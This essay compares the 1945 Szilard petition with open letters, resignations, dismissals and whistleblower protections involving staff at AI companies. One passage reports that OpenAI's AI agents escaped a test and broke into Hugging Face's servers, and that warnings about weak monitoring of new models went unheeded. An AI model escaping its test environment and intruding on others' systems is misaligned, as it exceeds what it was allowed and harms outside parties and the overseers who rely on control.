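Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, focuses more on the scientists who stayed. He searches Rhodes's history for the reasons that Szilard, Teller, Oppenheimer and others kept building a weapon they knew could wipe out humanity, and finds similar reasons among AI developers. He concludes that if superintelligent AI is feasible, people will very probably build it. He lists Szilard as a builder, which fairly describes most of Szilard's work during the war.

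The economist Albert Hirschman called objecting from inside an organization "voice" and leaving it "exit". The petition's signers used voice and stayed in their jobs, while Rotblat left and had to keep quiet. Neither course changed the government's plans. Rotblat's departure could not persuade colleagues who did not know why he had left, and the project could manage without one physicist.

Someone who resigns in public combines leaving with protest. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, signed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement in which AI company employees asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development. In September he quit and wrote of Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly", as Philbrick (2026) reported in Slate's newsletter.

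### The bargaining power of scarce staff

Staff who threaten to leave have more influence when their employer cannot easily replace them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, made this point two years before his essay on races, drawing on labour economics and recent protests rather than the Manhattan Project. He defined bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. AI staff had a lot of it. Specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and the companies' products needed constant maintenance, which made a long dispute expensive. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at the time that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

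Belfield's main example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract that Google was working on. In April 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The employees had objected to work that Google still needed people to do. But that August the public learned that Google was also developing a censored search engine for China. Two employees who opposed it called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

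AI may since have reduced this bargaining power. Two Anthropic employees described how AI has taken over some of their work in comments on the website of the statement Pacing the Frontier, copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Alex Cloud no longer writes code but gives high-level instructions to Claude, the company's model. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training Anthropic's models, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. If a company can use AI to do the work of someone who resigns, the resignation harms it less. However, the few people who still direct the research might become harder to replace, and Belfield's argument would then apply only to them.

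### A duty to speak

Other writers argue that people who build a dangerous technology have a duty to warn about it, whether or not anyone listens. Posner (2026), who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, compares AI engineers who raise alarms with Manhattan Project scientists who saw the dangers but "felt impotent" to limit them. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* opens with the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, not the petition. Posner says the scientists had deep concerns almost from the outset, but this oversimplifies Szilard's position, since he was still urging the government to work faster in January 1944. The letter also complicates the claim of impotence, because Szilard had great influence when he wanted the government to start building, though little when he wanted it to hold back.

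*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an essay on the site Common Dreams, has a different emphasis. Its summary draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and therefore a "profound moral and political responsibility". The Federation of American Scientists likewise believes that technically trained people have an "ethical obligation" to see that others use their work well. It restates this belief, and its origins in the Manhattan Project, at the front of its report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

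If the duty to dissent depends on influence, scientists as powerless as Posner describes would have had little duty to dissent. Szilard gave a better reason in his cover letter when he argued that secrecy left nobody else able to form an opinion. On that view, the duty comes from what insiders know, so it holds even if they are unlikely to succeed.

An earlier Common Dreams essay, *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* by the history student Eric Ross, names the petition and quotes its warning about "an era of devastation". Ross was answering the US Department of Energy, which had called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race, and he wanted governments to give up that race. He says that Szilard urged Truman not to use the bomb against Japan, but he leaves out the condition about surrender terms and so repeats the common mistake of treating the petition as a call for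 a ban. He uses the petition as evidence that scientists warned of an arms race and that wartime secrecy suppressed their dissent. He points out that nobody can claim ignorance now, because the warnings about AI are public. He says little about what an employee of an AI company should do.

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, addresses those employees directly in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). He asks what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s, and likes to think that he would have resigned with Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition. He describes the petition's request accurately but, like Belfield, wrongly says that it stopped with Byrnes. He returns to the petition when discussing the principle that people should not give power to those whom nobody can hold accountable. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein could choose whether to take the idea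 of a bomb to the government, but once they had, they lost control over what the government did with it.

Saunders therefore wants anyone in a race to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. One commenter applied this to the Manhattan Project and suggested that Germany's surrender should have triggered a special meeting to reconsider the work. Saunders thinks that for employees whose leaders ignore or isolate them, "the safest default option is to just leave".

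Saunders's own experience shows that objecting inside a company can achieve something. OpenAI's first draft of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous abilities in its models, did not say whether the company would release a system it knew to be at the "Critical" level of risk. Saunders and several colleagues objected while the draft was still open to changes, and OpenAI committed not to release such systems unless it could first reduce the risk. The chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, however. Saunders eventually resigned and planned to leave mostly quietly. He changed his mind when OpenAI gave him a non-disparagement agreement, under which departing staff who criticized the company could lose shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later took steps to withdraw these terms under pressure.

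### The comparisons AI staff have chosen

In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published the Right to Warn letter, asking for protection when they warn about risks. In the passages The Hill quoted, they based their case on weak government oversight and broad confidentiality agreements, and did not mention the Szilard petition.

Nobody mentioned Szilard or the petition in the 70 public comments that accompanied Pacing the Frontier on 28 July 2026. Three of the commenters made nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI systems that build better AI systems to a runaway chain reaction. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI with splitting the atom, for its benefits as well as its risks. Alex Zhao of OpenAI recalled the fear that a bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, and worried that competition with China would push people into similar gambles. Deseret News later quoted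 Fin Moorhouse of DeepMind, who wrote that scientists built control rods to govern the first reactor and that an "intelligence explosion" would need them too. Moorhouse didn't name Szilard either, though Szilard had conceived the chain reaction and helped to build that reactor.

Zhao's example makes the scientists sound more reckless than they were. They worried about the nitrogen in the air, not the oxygen, and they did calculations before the Trinity test. Arthur Compton recalled thinking that if the danger proved real, "these bombs must never be made". Still, the calculations did not fully settle the question. A commenter on Saunders's essay notes that Fermi and others kept checking them until the day of the test, and that a report on the problem ended by recommending further work.

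The signers probably chose these comparisons because of what they were asking for. Control rods are a good image for tools that could slow AI development. The petition fits less well, because Szilard's signers were trying to bypass their superiors, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed Pacing the Frontier themselves (Fortune, 2026).

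### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Her examples come mainly from governments and people designing AI treaties, not from writers who cite Szilard. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons stresses that nuclear weapons and AI do harm differently. A president who launches nuclear weapons kills people directly, while a company that releases an AI model may cause harm later, when other people misuse it. Two experts she quotes see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

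This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy nuclear treaties or wartime crash programmes. It matters much less for a lesson about dissent, which depends on who knows about a danger, who decides what to do, and whether staff can reach that person while the project still needs their work. The same questions apply to a drug company or an aircraft manufacturer.

Her distinction weakens the comparison in one respect. The petition's signers could see a single decision coming and ask one man to rule on it. If the harm from AI builds up over many releases, employees may never face a moment as clear as July 1945, and they will find it harder to tell when it is too late.

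Gibbons accepts the nuclear comparison as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. The signers of Szilard's petition, however, wanted one man, the President, to decide whether to use the atomic bomb. Members of Congress have since proposed limiting the President's power to order a nuclear first strike alone.

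## How does the position of AI company staff compare with that of the signers?

The University of Chicago ran the Met Lab under a government contract, so most of the signers were formally university staff. But the Army decided what they could say and to whom, and they could not mention the bomb in public. AI company staff work for private businesses and can criticize AI in a newspaper without committing a crime. But their contracts forbid them to reveal confidential information, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing, and a warning without that information is often less convincing.

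Like the Right to Warn letter and Pacing the Frontier, We Will Not Be Divided (February 2026) is an open letter by AI staff that can be compared with the petition. In it, Google and OpenAI employees opposed demands from the US Defense Department.

| | The petition (1945) | Right to Warn (2024) | We Will Not Be Divided (2026) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | University of Chicago, under government contract | Mainly OpenAI; also Google DeepMind | Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others |
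| Limits on public speech | Total secrecy | Confidentiality; for many who had left OpenAI, no criticism either | Confidentiality | Confidentiality |
| Addressed to | The President | AI companies | The signers' own executives | The US government |
| Request | Conditions on using the bomb | Freedom to warn about risks | Refusal of military demands | Tools that could slow AI development |
| Leverage | Very little, with the laboratory's work largely done | Press attention | The companies needed their staff, and the military wanted the models | Senior signers and their employers' support |
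| Possible reprisal | Dismissal, loss of clearance, prosecution | Dismissal, lawsuits, loss of shares | Dismissal | Slight at companies that endorsed it |

### The Right to Warn letter

The 13 people behind the Right to Warn letter did not ask any company to change its plans for AI. They wanted staff to be free to talk about the risks. VentureBeat printed the full text, in which they called on AI companies to:

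1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing such criticism by withholding shares or other benefits that staff have already earned;
2. give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
3. let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected;
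4. not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The 2024 signers' fourth request would have let staff go public if internal channels failed. The signers accepted that staff should first use a proper internal process, if one existed. Szilard used official channels, but when they failed he could not lawfully go to the press.

Thirteen people signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer then working at an AI company who gave his name. Szilard's co-signers all gave their names, though he tried to hide them from the Army in a sealed envelope.

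The money at stake helps explain the caution. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The press valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it to reveal that it existed, so the public learned of it only after someone had refused.

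Vox published the story on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then removed the clause from its standard exit agreements and released former staff from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Altman said he had not known the company could take shares back, while Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on the terms. These changes came before the letter of 4 June, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox investigation deserve most of the credit for them.

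OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Members of its own board led the committee. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators then asked OpenAI about its treatment of staff, including whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

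In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy that forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. Anthropic dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements. AIWI found that, as of January 2026, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. None of these changes lets staff publish confidential information as a last resort.

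Staff can also get into trouble for raising concerns inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later fired, said he received a formal HR warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. *OpenAI #8*, a review of the affair by the blogger thezvi, includes his account. If his account is accurate, OpenAI objected to an employee taking a concern to the board, which was supposed to supervise management.

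### Opposing the Pentagon

We Will Not Be Divided is the closest of the three letters to a refusal to work. Early in 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Google and OpenAI staff feared that the government would play the companies off against each other, and asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing. More than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed by 27 February, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, and others signed later.

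The common front ended when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, within hours of President Trump ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, though critics doubted that its wording was strong enough. As in 1945, the staff failed to stop the government from getting what it wanted, but this time the public could follow the dispute as it happened.

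These signers had more bargaining power than those of Szilard's petition, because the military wanted systems that the signers still had to maintain and improve. They used that power only to persuade, and did not threaten in the letter to strike or resign.

### Does Pacing the Frontier count as dissent?

Pacing the Frontier had far more signers. akrolsmir's launch-day copy of the list has 1,134, of whom 867 are named and 267 anonymous. By one rough count, signers made up 4% of staff across three companies combined: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The blogger thezvi reprints these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and cover every kind of job, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

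Szilard did better by this measure. The turnout in the Daniels poll implies that the polled sections had about 225 academic staff. His 70 signers equal nearly a third of that number, although the two groups did not match exactly.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which makes it hard to call dissent from an employer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed slowing AI development with White House officials. A commenter on thezvi's post argued that staff letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, but that this one was aimed at government policy. The commenter was reminded of physicists who had little influence when they opposed nuclear weapons, despite having built them.

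The 1939 letter to Roosevelt is a better parallel. In it, Szilard and Einstein asked the government to take up a problem that scientists could not handle alone. Like them, dissenting staff at AI companies want the government to begin something.

Some of the signers' own comments are blunter and more critical than the agreed statement. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building systems smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" and guessed that each company's communications team had fought over the wording. thezvi replied that stronger language would have reduced the number of signatures. Szilard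 also softened his draft of 3 July to gain signatures.

The companies' support also opens the statement to a charge of self-interest, and some critics dismissed it as driven by profit. The leading companies could gain from a slowdown if it held back smaller rivals or if they wrote the rules themselves. Some signers had similar worries. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands.

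Defenders reply that the signers come from companies that compete fiercely. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that agreement among such "bitter rivalries" was a warning worth attention. The signers also asked only for preparation, which would not restrict anyone yet. These are fair replies to the claim that the concern is fake, but they don't show that the eventual rules would be fair to newcomers, which nobody can judge until someone proposes them.

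The government's first response was modest. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the statement on 4 August, when it had more than 1,300 signers, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The Next Web reported later that month that President Trump wanted some guardrails but warned that too much action could hamper American companies competing with China.

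### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, covers both sides. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

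The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

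OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping model designs secret, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing its evidence. Groves also treated Szilard as a security risk, though his investigators found nothing.

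Wang had signed Pacing the Frontier and written in her comment that "we need to have a real slowdown option". There is no sign that OpenAI, which had itself endorsed the statement, held this against her. The researchers say the trouble came from their dealings with outsiders.

Unlike Szilard, the AI company staff soon had help from Congress. In 1945, most members of Congress did not know about the bomb. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

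### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws would not have helped Szilard, because he did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. He objected to a decision that Truman had the legal power to make. AI staff often have the same difficulty, since few laws limit what AI companies may build.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap in legal protection with an invented case. A company's tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. It may not clearly have broken any law, so an employee who reported the results in confidence to a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired them.

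The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Staff could not waive this protection by contract. The bill had not passed by mid-2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

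California already has a law of this kind, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also requires some developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). The largest developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees one of these companies ignoring its framework can now report a breach of the law.

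The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. But it protects only workers who report a breach of EU rules or conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules.

None of the American measures clearly covers what the OpenAI researchers say they were doing. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill protects reports to government officials or within the company, but not reports to the media or watchdog groups. SB 53 has a similar limit. METR and Redwood Research are private organizations of the kind the Right to Warn signers wanted staff to be able to approach.

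Even a whistleblower law that stopped Groves from punishing the signers would not have required him to forward their petition.

### Would a dissent channel have got past Groves?

Some government agencies have formal procedures for staff dissent. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to object to a policy without alleging wrongdoing. Their message goes to the department's policy planning staff, who pass it to the Secretary of State and normally reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employees can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. A state-run AI project, like the one a congressional commission recommended in 2024, could adopt a similar system.

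In 1945 such a channel would have saved most of the 13 days that the petition spent with Compton, Nichols and Groves. If Szilard could have written directly to the Secretary of War's office, the petition would have arrived around 20 July. But Stimson was at Potsdam, and his staff filed the petition when they eventually received it, so a channel that ended with the Secretary of War would have bypassed Groves without reaching Truman.

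A dissent channel like the State Department's would have worked in July 1945 only if it ended with the President and gave the officials in between no power to judge whether the petition served a "useful purpose". It would also have needed a much shorter deadline, because even 30 working days is six weeks. The State Department's channel is open only to its own employees, so this one would have had to admit contractors as well, because the Met Lab's scientists worked for a university.

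Dissent can also reach decision-makers without changing their decisions. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the Dissent Channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. At OpenAI, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress. A channel that kept a record for Congress or a regulator would at least have made the warnings harder to omit.

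### Do technical staff have any right to a say?

Teller thought that having worked on the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide how the country used it. The same objection applies to AI staff. Someone who trains models has no particular insight into Chinese politics, and nobody elected the 4% who signed Pacing the Frontier.

The petition stands up well to this objection because its signers asked the President to make the decision and claimed no veto. The signers of Pacing the Frontier also left the decision to others. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that the pace of AI should be settled by society "through democratic processes rather than left to individual labs".

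The objection is stronger against We Will Not Be Divided, whose signers wanted companies to refuse what an elected government had asked for. A private company is normally free to turn down a customer, and Congress can pass a law if it thinks the refusal harms the country. But if all the leading companies had refused together, as the signers hoped, the military would have had no comparable model to buy, which would have been close to a veto.

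Staff have the strongest claim to be heard on what they know best, such as what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They are no more expert on diplomacy or war than other well-informed citizens. The same limit applies to insiders who support the official plan, as the Scientific Panel did in 1945. Altman has been discussing the pace of AI development with the White House, though he has no more of a mandate from voters than the people who work for him.
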